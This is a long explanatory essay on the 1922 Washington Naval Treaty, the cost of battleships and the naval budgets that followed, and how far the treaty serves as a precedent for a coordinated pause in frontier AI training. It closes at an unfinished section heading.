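# The Washington Naval Treaty as a model for a coordinated pause in AI development, and who would gain financially from one

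## The naval comparison and what a coordinated pause in AI would mean

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It limited their fleets of capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers by which navies then ranked one another, and barred them from starting to build new ones for ten years, with listed exceptions. Some writers on AI policy now treat the treaty as a precedent for a coordinated pause, in which several AI developers or states agree to stop training more capable models for a time, each on condition that the others do.

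In 2023 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments", but they carried on. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked for a worldwide means of pausing. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) treats this as the old worry with apparently more rational arguments. By then the developers had far more money at stake. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI buildout as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. The governments of 1922 faced a bill for battleships that they did not want to pay. The naval comparison raises the question of whether AI developers are in a similar position, and whether that explains any of their interest in slowing down.

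### Training runs and the chips they use

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that turn an input into an output. A training run sets these parameters. Computers feed the network examples, measure the error in its output, shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeat. As a rule of thumb, this takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so training a network of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. This total is the run's training compute, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A frontier training run is meant to produce a model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached.

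The number of chips needed to train a model depends on how many operations the training takes and how soon it must finish. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that sixteen H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, need about a week to perform 10²² operations (FLOP). At that speed, they would need nearly eight years to train a model like the Chinese DeepSeek-R1, which took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 190 years for a run of 10²⁶. To finish the larger run in three months, a company would need about 12,000 chips working together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips alone would cost nearly $400 million, not counting the building, electricity or failed experiments.

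Data centers on this scale are expensive and hard to hide, as battleships under construction were. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that data centers and their power supplies are visible from outside. An agreement could also require operators to hand over logs of what their chips had been doing.

### Halt, cap and pacing

People who talk about "slowing AI down" may have different restrictions in mind. The simplest is a halt, in which nobody trains a more capable model until the agreement ends. Its naval counterpart is the ten-year building holiday. A halt could also start in response to test results instead of on a fixed date. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed that all frontier developers stop certain research and development when safety tests reveal sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model.

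A compute cap is a legal limit on the compute used to train a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets out an early version. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The closest parallel in the 1922 treaty is the limit on the displacement of a single ship.

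AI can keep improving even under a cap set well below current practice, because better data and better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Scher and colleagues therefore add restrictions on research to their limits on training. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, record disagreement over whether a threshold should cover only a model's initial training or also its later refinement and the computing used to run it.

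Pacing means slowing the rate at which capabilities advance. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take long enough over each advance to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. It remains unclear how anyone would tell whether a developer was pacing itself. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists three possible measures, none of which the industry has settled on: the models' capabilities, the allocation of computing power, and how a company divides its resources between running current systems and developing new ones. The naval treaty is little help here because it fixed the number and size of ships but not how fast they could improve.

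An agreement only to give warning is weaker than any of these. Daley considers one in which the United States and China declare their large training runs and let each other check the declarations, while both continue developing AI.

A halt, a cap and pacing would affect a developer's costs very differently. A halt frees the money that would have gone into the next training run. Under a cap, a developer may keep spending on research, data and the chips that serve its customers. Pacing might save nothing if the company pays the same staff and rents the same data centers for longer.

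### The comparison as an argument

Put as strongly as it will go, the naval comparison has three premises.

1. Several rivals spend heavily on building something, and much of that spending only keeps each of them in its place relative to the others.
2. Each would stop if it could be sure that the others were stopping too.
3. A limit that binds them all leaves the ranking roughly as it was and saves every one of them money.

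If all three conditions hold, the rivals have reason to sign an agreement whatever they think of what they are building. For example, a finance minister who thought battleships were valuable could still want both sides to have fewer.

The obstacle is a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly for itself and all end up with a result they like less. Suppose two developers would both rather stop. If only one does, it loses customers, staff and rank to the other. Neither can be sure what the other will do, so both carry on. Stopping alone would also gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

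Axios calls the laboratories' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. Strictly speaking, that is harder to resolve than the situation in premise 2, because in a prisoner's dilemma each party does better by continuing even when it knows the other has stopped. An agreement therefore needs both inspection and a penalty for cheating. If premise 2 is true, each party prefers to stop once the others have, and needs only assurance that they have stopped. Reliable inspection would then be most of what an agreement needs. Much of the disagreement about whether an AI pause could last is about which of these situations the developers and their governments are in.

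Each premise has problems when applied to AI. Unlike battleships, AI models bring in revenue, so developers spend partly to build a product and not just to secure a place in the ranking. On premise 2, Daley allows that a large enough lead in AI might give a lasting and decisive advantage. A leader who believed this would have no incentive to accept monitoring, let alone a stop.

Premise 3 looks different to the leader than to a follower. Amodei gives the leader's version almost word for word when he presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". To a follower, a limit that preserves the ranking is a limit that keeps them behind. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, failed for something like this reason. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*,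 Hatz (2025) reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that an AI agreement which locked in one country's lead would look no fairer to its rivals. Yet in 1922 Japan signed a treaty that allowed it three tons of capital ship for every five of America's. This is much of the reason the naval case appeals to people who hope for an agreement between a leader and a follower.

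### Two uses of the same treaty

People can draw two conclusions from the treaty, and evidence for one does little to support the other. The more modest conclusion is that rivals can agree to limits. Five competing naval powers did so with no government above them to enforce the agreement, so an AI agreement is at least conceivable. The countries' reasons for signing hardly matter to this argument, which depends on showing that the naval limits held for a useful length of time and that inspectors could find something to measure in AI.

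The other conclusion is that if the naval powers gave up battleships largely because they were tired of paying for them, a developer who proposes a pause may also be tired of paying and be using talk of danger as a respectable cover. Finke allows for this possibility when he describes a race among actors who "wish, or claim to wish" to slow down. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) is blunter about timing, noting that the company's June appeal came days after it reportedly filed to sell shares to the public.

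A developer's reasons for signing matter a great deal, and its accounts help show whether saving money could be one of them. A company that would lose more in sales than it saved on chips has no such motive. Even a proven wish to save money would not show that the danger is imaginary, since a government can be short of funds and right about an arms race. A separate suspicion is that a leading company wants a pause to preserve its lead, which it could want even if it had plenty of money.

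### Who has drawn the comparison

It is not clear who first applied the treaty to AI. Most sources that make the comparison do so only in passing. Finke discusses it a little more fully, as one of eight cases in a survey of how international agreements end. Finke includes the treaty because it set numerical limits, such as those on displacement and gun size, for technology that did not yet exist. Partly because of the naval treaty's "relative success", Finke would omit any clause allowing individual withdrawal from an AI agreement if no state outside it had a realistic chance of catching up.

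*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, treats the same history as a warning. It argues that the other powers spent years fitting their navies to the treaty, only for Japan to leave and build as it pleased. It expects AI to be worse because a research program that complies with an agreement looks just like one that does not: "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain." Scher and colleagues, who cite the treaty's list of ships in a footnote to their draft, in effect propose training compute as the equivalent. The R Street Institute has good grounds for saying that a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what the model can do. But an inspector does not need a perfect measure of capability to establish that a building full of chips has carried out more operations than an agreement allows. Finke raises a harder objection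 to limiting compute, which is that training runs within the limit will produce more capable models over time.

People discussing pauses in other technologies online have also cited the treaty as a possible example of overhang, meaning capacity that builds up during a restriction and allows a sudden jump when it ends. One participant looked for fleet statistics to test the idea but decided they were too unreliable to use.

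The arguments in these cases concern whether limits hold, how parties leave them and what happens afterwards, not money. The historian Niall Ferguson comes closer to the subject of cost in a June 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution, where he describes the constraints on the AI races among companies and between superpowers as only "financial and physical". But he looks for parallels in the late 1950s and early 1960s, during the nuclear arms race.

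### Naval or nuclear

Most people in the field would also look to nuclear history. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, observes that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over some fifty others, and Hatz found 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. AI companies make nuclear comparisons too. When Anthropic called for a means of pausing, it offered agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. An OpenAI employee quoted by Axios likened the coming acceleration to a runaway chain reaction.

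There are decent reasons to prefer the nuclear comparison. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the existential scale of the danger, how familiar nuclear deterrence is to people who work on AI, and the long record of hostile superpowers devising ways to check on each other. Anyone who mainly wants to know how to verify an agreement, or how governments behave when they fear catastrophe, will learn more from nuclear arms control than from the naval treaty.

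On cost, the naval case is a better comparison for AI than nuclear arms control. Nuclear weapons could have destroyed both sides, and Daley notes that some of the agreements about them rested partly on an acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability. Because fear explains much of why rivals made such agreements, they are poor evidence of what rivals do when their main concern is cost. Capital ships didn't threaten anyone with extinction, but they were slow to build and very expensive, and each navy valued them largely because the others had them. *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, in The National Interest, recounts that the world was in a sharp postwar downturn when Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, named the ships he wanted stopped or scrapped. The naval treaty is therefore a good place to look for evidence that the wish to save money can help produce arms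 control.

The analogy is far from perfect, but Hatz argues that a historical analogy can be useful where it fails, because the failure shows which policies will not transfer. One obvious difference is that the parties to the 1922 treaty were governments spending tax revenue on battleships that had no customers, whereas most frontier AI developers are companies spending investors' money in the hope of earning it back.

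## The 1921–22 bargain: why five naval powers agreed to stop building battleships

By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning new battleships. The American buildup began in August 1916, when Congress authorized a navy as strong as any other power's, as Goldstein and Maurer recount in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). President Woodrow Wilson wanted the ships partly to put pressure on Britain, after a wartime quarrel over the rights of neutral shipping. The navy wanted them for a possible war against Japan. The program called for sixteen capital ships, and by late 1921 American yards had finished one and were building the other fifteen.

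Under its "eight-eight" plan, Japan wanted eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers, which carried a battleship's guns but had less armor so they could go faster. Its navy had regarded the United States as a potential enemy since 1907. Japanese planners expected the American fleet to cross the Pacific in a war, and they intended to destroy it in one great battle when it arrived.

Britain still had the strongest navy, but its newest designs existed mostly on paper. At the end of the war it had canceled three sister ships of the battlecruiser *Hood*, hoping that the United States would show similar restraint. This unilateral pause failed because American yards kept building. Prime Minister David Lloyd George did not want to start building again. Britain owed a huge war debt to American lenders, and he feared that paying for new ships through higher taxes or more borrowing would stifle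 its economic recovery. Yet during the winter of 1920–21 his government reluctantly decided that it had to compete by building at least eight new capital ships, and perhaps twelve.

### What the ships cost

The United States had already spent more than $330 million on its fifteen unfinished ships, according to the conference's opening speeches by President Warren Harding and his secretary of state, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921). That is about $22 million a ship, with much of the work still to do. The *Hood*, which Britain finished in 1920, had cost about £6 million. At that price, eight to twelve new British ships would have cost £48 million to £72 million, and the planned ships were bigger. Running costs were extra. Admiral Jellicoe, whom the British government sent around the empire in 1919 to survey its naval needs, wanted sixteen capital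 ships in the Pacific and estimated that the fleet would cost £14 million a year to operate.

Naval spending was a heavier burden for Japan than for the United States or Britain. In 1921 the navy took close to a third of Japan's national budget. The American navy took about an eighth of federal spending, and the federal budget was small relative to the economy. The British navy took under a tenth of a budget enlarged by interest on the war debt.

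Each new ship also reduced the value of the old ones. The unfinished American ships would have averaged about 41,000 tons, compared with less than 28,000 for the eighteen that the United States eventually kept. A navy that stopped building would therefore have fallen behind even if it kept every ship it had. Hector Bywater, a contemporary naval analyst quoted by Goldstein and Maurer, called the Anglo-German race before 1914 "a mere bagatelle" by comparison.

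### Hughes's offer

Earlier attempts at a limit had failed. The Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 produced only resolutions that governments should study the question. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, Lloyd George pressed the Americans for a naval agreement, but Britain and the United States could not agree on the relative size of their fleets. A British mission to Washington later that year also failed.

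When the Washington conference opened on November 12, 1921, Secretary of State Hughes proposed that everyone stop building at once. Most informed observers had expected at best a managed build-up, in which the United States would finish its 1916 program and the others would build enough to keep their relative positions. Hughes argued that rules for continuing the competition would not work because one building program always led to another. He proposed that the three largest navies start no capital ships for at least ten years and that the proportions between them be based on their existing strength.

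Hughes then proposed that the United States scrap all fifteen of the ships it was building and fifteen older battleships, a total of 845,740 tons according to The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*. The written proposal also listed British and Japanese ships to be scrapped, many by name. A news item in The Spectator (1921) put the three countries' total at 66 ships, which would leave Britain with 22, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10. The tonnage to be scrapped, including four planned British ships that had not yet been laid down, came to nearly 1.9 million.

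The offer was partly self-interested. Harding had campaigned for a big navy but doubted that Congress would keep paying for one. If the other powers rejected a generous proposal, he could blame them and ask for the money to finish the 1916 program. Henry Cabot Lodge, a senator and one of the American delegates, wrote in his diary a month beforehand that he did not for a moment believe Britain or Japan would accept. The historian Roger Dingman concludes that the United States shaped its proposal mainly for domestic political reasons, and Goldstein and Maurer endorse his judgment.

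The other naval powers accepted most of the American proposal, and the United States had to scrap ships. An AI developer could likewise propose a pause expecting its rivals to refuse. Harding's case suggests that such a proposal is still worth answering if it is specific enough that the proposer can be held to it.

### Sixty percent or seventy

Japan accepted the American plan in principle, but its naval planners insisted on a capital-ship fleet 70 percent as large as America's, rather than the 60 percent Hughes had offered.

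Both navies had reason to fight over ten percentage points, because the difference decided whether an American offensive across the Pacific looked feasible. In the same volume, the historian Sadao Asada explains that Japan's naval staff had learned from intelligence reports that the Americans thought they needed at least a three-to-two advantage to fight their way across the ocean. If Japan's fleet were 70 percent the size of the American fleet, the American advantage would be 1.43 to 1, which was slightly too small. At 60 percent, it would be 1.67 to 1, which was enough.

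Hughes refused to argue about what each country needed. In the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a telegram of November 1921, he explains that the Americans had based their figures on existing strength, counting work already done on unfinished ships. On that basis, he maintained, the true ratio was "nearer 10–5 than 10–6". He argued that letting countries claim more based on national need would return them to competitive building. Existing strength gave the negotiation a fixed point, though it favored the country with the most unfinished ships.

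The Japanese delegation was split between two unrelated admirals named Kato. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the delegation, had designed the eight-eight plan, but he had also told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, "we are simply not up to it". His chief naval adviser, Kato Kanji, thought American wealth was a reason for Japan to keep a large fleet in peacetime, since the United States could turn its factories over to warships once fighting began. The minister overruled him. When Kato Kanji wired his dissent to Tokyo behind the minister's back, he found that the minister had already secured the government's approval through a private channel.

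In early December 1921, Kato Tomosaburo still needed a way to justify the 60 percent ratio to his own people and said he would "like to be helped by suggestions," according to minutes reproduced in Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a 1936 State Department record. He proposed that the United States add no fortifications or naval bases in Guam, the Philippines or Hawaii, and that Japan do the same on several of its own islands. Hughes suggested instead that either country could fortify its islands after giving notice, and the other could then cancel the whole naval agreement. He was eventually willing to consider a freeze on fortifications, but only as part of a wider settlement that included the ratio the United States had proposed.

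The freeze, Article XIX of the treaty, covered Guam and the Philippines but exempted Hawaii and Singapore, where Britain later built up a major base. Japan gained a good deal from it, because a battle fleet needs docks, fuel and repair yards within reach, and without them near Japan the Americans could not easily use the advantage in ships that the ratio gave them. Goldstein and Maurer judge that the exchange left Japan dominant in the western Pacific. Kato Tomosaburo had considered the bases more important than the exact ratio from the start. Kato Kanji never accepted the exchange, and on the day Japan agreed to 60 percent he was heard shouting that for him war with America began now.

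Without Japan's knowledge, American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's secret instructions to its delegation, so Hughes knew the lowest ratio that Japan would accept. This probably made it easier for him to hold out for 60 percent, but it probably wasn't why Japan was willing to agree. By Asada's account, Kato had decided on hearing Hughes's speech that Japan had no choice but to accept.

### The *Mutsu*, and the French

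A dispute over the new Japanese battleship *Mutsu* nearly upset the arrangement. Hughes had listed it for scrapping as unfinished, but Kato replied that it had already steamed 500 miles and had just entered service. The Japanese public had paid for it enthusiastically, and schoolchildren had sent donations. The Americans gave way in mid-December, as Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio*, a New Zealand newspaper report, announced at the time.

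Letting Japan keep one ship led to other changes. Japan gave up the older *Settsu* instead. The United States finished two battleships it had offered to scrap and agreed to dispose of two old ones once the new ones were ready. Britain was allowed to build two entirely new battleships in return for giving up four old ones. This pleased Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, who had worried that ten idle years would ruin the shipyards and leave Britain unable to rearm.

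France wanted 350,000 tons of capital ships, slightly more than Japan, and objected to equality with Italy. It settled for 175,000 tons and equality. France had no large building program to bargain away, and it could not afford one because it was rebuilding after the war. But it refused any limit on the number of its cruisers and submarines, and Britain rejected the American proposal to apply the same ratios to cruisers. The conference therefore set no limit on the number of smaller warships.

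### The terms

The table below shows the tonnage the treaty allotted. The last row gives the American proposal of November 1921, before the changes over the *Mutsu*. The treaty's full text is in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of the Foreign Relations of the United States series.

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships kept at first | 18 | 22 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
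| Eventual limit on capital ships (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Ships to scrap or cancel, as proposed | 30 | 19, plus 4 planned | 17, plus 8 planned | None named | None named |

The treaty limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons, and each country's total tonnage was a multiple of that limit. The United States and Britain could each have fifteen ships of the maximum size, Japan nine, and France and Italy five each. The 5:5:3 ratio for the United States, Britain and Japan is 15:15:9 simplified.

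| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| New capital ships | No more than 35,000 tons each, with guns of no more than 16 inches |
| Aircraft carriers | No more than 27,000 tons each, except that a power could build two of up to 33,000 tons within its total |
| Cruisers and other warships | No more than 10,000 tons each, with guns of no more than 8 inches on new ships; no limit on numbers |
| Building holiday | No new capital ships before November 12, 1931, apart from the two British ships, scheduled French and Italian replacements from 1927, and replacements for accidental losses |
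| Replacement | A new ship could take over from an old one 20 years after the old one's completion, with work starting no sooner than 17 years after it |
| Modernization | Up to 3,000 tons per ship for protection against aircraft and submarines |
| Scrapping | For the first group of ships, removal of weapons and other fighting equipment within 6 months, and final disposal within 18 |
| Outsiders | No transfer of warships to foreign navies, and no building of oversized warships for them |
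| Duration | Until the end of 1936, or later if no power gave two years' notice |

The treaty measured ships by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Without a common rule, each navy could have used whichever method made its ships look smallest.

The treaty named the capital ships that each power could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their others, finished or not, by sinking them, breaking them up or turning them into targets. Each could also convert two of the condemned ships into aircraft carriers, which the treaty allowed "in order to effect economy".

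### What Japan gave up

The treaty's schedule for Japan, in the copy on ibiblio, lists ten older ships for disposal, aged between ten and twenty years. One was the *Mikasa*, Japan's flagship when it defeated Russia at Tsushima in 1905. These ships had sentimental value but would have been of little use against modern battleships.

The schedule also lists six unfinished ships: the *Amagi*, *Akagi*, *Kaga*, *Tosa*, *Takao* and *Atago*. Together they would have displaced about 255,000 tons, more than four-fifths of the tonnage of the ten capital ships Japan kept. Japan also dropped eight planned ships whose keels it had not yet laid. It later finished the *Akagi* and the *Kaga* as aircraft carriers.

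After that, the schedule lists no new ships until 1931. Japan could then start one 35,000-ton ship a year, finish the first in 1934 and retire its old ships as the new ones were completed. By 1942, nine new battleships would have replaced the original ten.

Japan, the United States and Britain kept the fleets they had and gave up most of the new ships they wanted. Goldstein and Maurer point out that arms control theorists expect states to do the opposite, scrapping obsolete weapons and protecting their most promising ones. An AI halt that left existing models in service would follow the same pattern as the treaty.

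### Compliance without inspectors

The treaty required each power to tell the others which ships it intended to replace, and when it authorized the new ones, laid their keels and finished them. Each power also had to report each new ship's displacement, length, width and depth in the water. The treaty gave nobody the right to enter a foreign shipyard.

Other navies could check those measurements, which put rough bounds on a ship's tonnage because a floating ship displaces its own weight in water. For example, a hull 660 feet long at the waterline, 106 feet wide and 30 feet deep below it would fit in a box of about 2.1 million cubic feet. If the hull fills 57 percent of that box, it displaces about 1.2 million cubic feet of seawater, which weighs some 34,000 tons at 35 cubic feet to the ton. A foreign naval officer could estimate length and width from a photograph. Depth was harder to judge,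 and a government could misstate the tonnage by a few thousand tons, but it could not pass off a 45,000-ton battleship as a cruiser.

A signatory could not easily build a battleship in secret. Few yards had slipways long enough for a capital ship, and the treaty's schedule allowed about three years between laying a keel and completing the vessel. The rivals already knew a great deal about one another's yards. For example, the American proposal of 1921 distinguished between Japanese ships that were afloat, those on the slipway and two for which Japan had only gathered materials. Everyone knew that the *Mutsu* existed, and the argument over it concerned how complete it was.

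The treaty set no penalty for cheating, but the other powers could respond by building again. This was a usable threat because warships took so long to build that a navy that spotted an illegal hull in its first year could start building in response before the ship was finished. Hughes had also wanted to ban making engines, guns and hull sections for a replacement ship before it was officially approved. The final treaty left out this ban, which would have stopped countries from stockpiling parts for a sudden burst of construction.

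Hughes's proposal did not limit naval aircraft, because navies could easily adapt commercial planes. AI chips pose a similar difficulty, because a company can use the same chips to train a new model or to serve its customers.

### Why they signed

The signatories said they wanted to save money. The treaty's opening words give its purposes as keeping the peace and reducing "the burdens of competition in armament", and Harding told the delegates that the cost alone would be reason enough to disarm. There is good evidence that cost was reason enough for Japan. Kato Tomosaburo believed that a continued race meant financial ruin, and said so in private as well as in parliament. British ministers had similar fears. Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy* cites a telegram in which the foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, showed concern that if the conference failed, Britain would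 face an arms race it could not afford.

Cost explains less of the American decision. The United States offered to end the race although it was the country best able to pay for it. It had the world's largest economy, and even the British Admiralty calculated that the Americans could stay ahead in an all-out competition. Their difficulty was political, since Congress had rejected Wilson's 1919 plan for a still larger fleet and the public had little enthusiasm for the existing one.

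Some writers conclude from this that the treaty hardly mattered. Bruce Berkowitz, whose argument Goldstein and Maurer discuss, holds that domestic politics would have stopped the battleships anyway. Maurer replies that Britain had already resolved to build, that Harding intended to use a foreign refusal to revive the American building program, and that later naval conferences showed how easily such talks could fail. Maurer is persuasive about what the governments intended, but less so about whether Congress would have voted the money, which nobody can now settle. At the least, the treaty turned a probable American slowdown into a commitment that Britain and Japan could rely on when they canceled their own ships.

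Expense also cannot explain the timing, because the same governments were short of money in 1919, when Britain and the United States failed to agree. By 1921 Britain had accepted that the American battle fleet could equal its own, which removed the main obstacle. Cancelling the American ships under construction would also still have saved much of their cost. Goldstein and Maurer estimate that after another year of work five American battleships and two battlecruisers would have been more than half finished, and they doubt that politicians would then have been willing to scrap them.

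Public opinion made the offer hard to refuse. Churches, peace societies and newly enfranchised women campaigned for disarmament, and Hughes's speech was instantly popular. The admirals at the conference had not expected the offer and could do little to resist it. But the public had no view on whether Japan should have 60 or 70 percent of American tonnage, and public support for disarmament could not make Japan feel safe with the smaller figure.

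The naval agreement depended on political treaties that the powers negotiated alongside it. In the Four-Power Treaty, the United States, Britain, France and Japan promised to respect one another's island possessions in the Pacific and to consult if a dispute arose. It replaced the alliance between Britain and Japan, which the Americans had seen as a possible coalition against them. The Nine-Power Treaty committed its signatories to respect China's independence and keep trade with China open to all countries.

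These agreements mattered more in Tokyo than the tonnage ratio. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*, Warren reported in December 1921 that the Japanese foreign minister had presented the matter to the emperor's advisers as part of a general Pacific settlement. The minister argued that Britain, France and the United States would stand together and that Japan must not be isolated. The advisers understood that Japan would give up its claim to 70 percent and did not discuss the concession.

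The Americans, too, saw the ships as one part of a larger exchange. Norman Davis, an American diplomat at the 1936 meeting that Pell recorded, said that at Washington his country had agreed to "surrender our position of superiority in the Pacific" in return for a pledge of political stability. Cost gave the powers a reason to want a limit, but they could decide what limit was safe to accept only by dealing with bases, alliances and China at the same time.

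## What happened to naval spending, and why the limits ended in 1936

The three largest naval powers all spent less on their navies in the mid-1920s than in 1921, as they had wanted, but only part of the saving came from the treaty. Britain and the United States had been cutting back their wartime fleets since 1919 and would probably have cut further without an agreement. Japan was still paying for a growing fleet when the conference opened, so its budgets show most clearly what the treaty saved.

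### Naval budgets from 1919 to 1935

Most of the British figures below come from answers to members of Parliament, published in Hansard, the official record of debates, as *Royal Navy expenditure* and *New construction British Empire and Japan*. The second answer also gives the money Japan voted for new ships up to 1930. Japan's total budgets for 1921 and 1922 come from a Dutch embassy report in Warshipsresearch's *Japanese preliminary defence budget* (2022), and the total for 1923 comes from the Auckland Star's *Japanese Budget* (1923), converted at ten yen to the pound. The American figures come from the Evening Post's *United States Navy* (1921) and Hansard's *Expenditure international comparison*. The British estimate for 1935 comes from The Naval Review's *Depression and Recession*.

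| Financial year beginning | Britain, whole navy (£m) | Britain, new ships (£m) | Japan, whole navy (m yen) | Japan, new ships (m yen) | United States, whole navy ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 154.1 | – | – | – | – |
| 1920 | 92.5 | – | – | 231.9 | – |
| 1921 | 76.0 | 5.0 | 499 | 273.3 | 410 |
| 1922 | 57.5 | 3.7 | 394 | 225.3 | – |
| 1923 | 54.1 | 5.5 | 276 | 116.3 | – |
| 1924 | 55.7 | 7.3 | 238 | 88.0 | 322 |
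| 1927 | 58.1 | 11.2 | – | 90.0 | – |
| 1930 | 52.3 | 6.3 | – | 81.6 | – |
| 1932 | 50.2 | – | – | – | – |
| 1933 | 53.4 | – | 404 | 78 | – |
| 1935 | 64.9 | – | 530 | 176 | – |

The table mixes budgeted and actual spending and is not adjusted for prices, which fell steeply in Britain after 1920. It is good enough to show when the large changes came.

### How much of the saving came from the treaty

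British naval spending fell by £78 million between 1919 and 1921, before the treaty was signed. That was three-quarters of the total fall from 1919 to the low point in 1932. Much of the early drop came from demobilization and from the government's 1919 instruction to the services to assume that the empire would fight no great war for ten years. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*, treats this "Ten Year Rule" as evidence that Britain had already decided to shrink its navy.

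Spending fell by another £18.5 million in 1922. Only £1.3 million of this came from lower spending on new ships, because Britain was building so few. Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the navy, planned to cut 20,000 officers and men and discharge more than 10,000 dockyard workers. In a memorandum reported by The Spectator, he said that only prompt ratification of the treaty by every signatory could justify these cuts. But the government had also asked a committee of businessmen under Sir Eric Geddes to find savings across government, and the committee made its naval recommendations without counting anything the conference might save. Austen Chamberlain told the Commons in May 1922 that the navy's estimates were £16.3 million lower than those the committee had seen. He warned that some of the reduction, such as smaller purchases of oil fuel, might not recur, according to Hansard (1922).

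The ships Britain never built are a better measure of its savings. Lloyd George's government had thought it needed eight to twelve capital ships, and Britain built two under the treaty. At the price of the *Hood*, the other six to ten would have cost £36 million to £60 million. Over five years, that would have been £7 million to £12 million a year, roughly an eighth to a fifth of what the navy cost in the mid-1920s. The true figure could be higher, since the planned ships were bigger than the *Hood*, or lower, since a later government might have canceled some of them.

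Japan's naval budget fell by about 260 million yen between 1921 and 1924, with lower spending on new ships accounting for some 185 million of that. The navy's share of the national budget fell from close to a third to about 15 percent over the same period, according to the Admiralty's figures in Hansard (1925).

Some of this would have happened without a treaty. In November 1921, as the conference was starting, Japan's finance minister cut the navy's request for 1922 from 479 million yen to 394 million. He said the cut would not affect the eight-eight plan, but the Dutch naval staff did not believe him. Costlow notes that Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister, had privately given up on the plan and wanted an opportunity to scrap it. Even so, he would have found it much harder to stop building while the Americans were finishing fifteen ships.

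About 85 percent of the fall in Japan's spending on new ships came before the earthquake that destroyed much of Tokyo and Yokohama in September 1923, so the earthquake is a less likely explanation than it seems. The budget that parliament had passed that March provided only 116 million yen for new ships. The cost of rebuilding may help to explain why the figure then dropped to 88 million and stayed near there for the rest of the decade.

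The treaty's effect on American spending is harder to isolate. Two months before the conference, the Navy Department asked for about $410 million for the following year, the same amount it was then receiving. By 1924 the estimate was about a fifth lower. A House subcommittee reported in March 1922 that naval cuts would save at least $175 million in the coming year. Evening Star's *America's Navy* (1922), a New Zealand newspaper report, put the part directly due to the conference at only $9 million. The digitized text is poor and may be missing a digit, so the figure is weak evidence by itself.

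Better evidence that the treaty was not the only restraint on Congress is that Congress did not spend the money on cruisers and submarines, which the treaty left free. Major Jon T. Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the Naval Academy, counts one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines authorized between 1923 and 1932, fewer than the treaties allowed. Congress also cut the navy's pay budget below what it needed to man its existing ships. Hoffman concludes that the treaties were a symptom of the public mood and that neither the American nor the British navy would have been bigger without them.

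That goes a little too far, because Costlow points out that Congress was also slow to pay for new ships because it expected another agreement to limit or scrap them. The treaty therefore saved some money indirectly, by making warships look like a bad investment. But the navy also used the ratio to argue for more money. Time reported that when the Budget Bureau cut $70 million from the navy's request after ratification, Assistant Secretary Theodore Roosevelt Jr. protested to President Coolidge that the country would slip from its proper place in the 5:5:3 ratio.

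Naval spending was low in the early 1930s more because of the Depression than the treaty limits. In 1931, Congress cut construction money for the year in progress, and it voted none for the next two years. British ministers found more than £4.5 million of savings in 1932, including £1.3 million from delaying a year's new ships by six months, according to Hansard (1932).

The treaty probably accounts for most of the fall in Japan's spending on new ships. In Britain, it mainly prevented an increase. In the United States, it saved the government the cost of finishing the 1916 battleships, though Congress might not have funded them anyway.

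### Where the competition went

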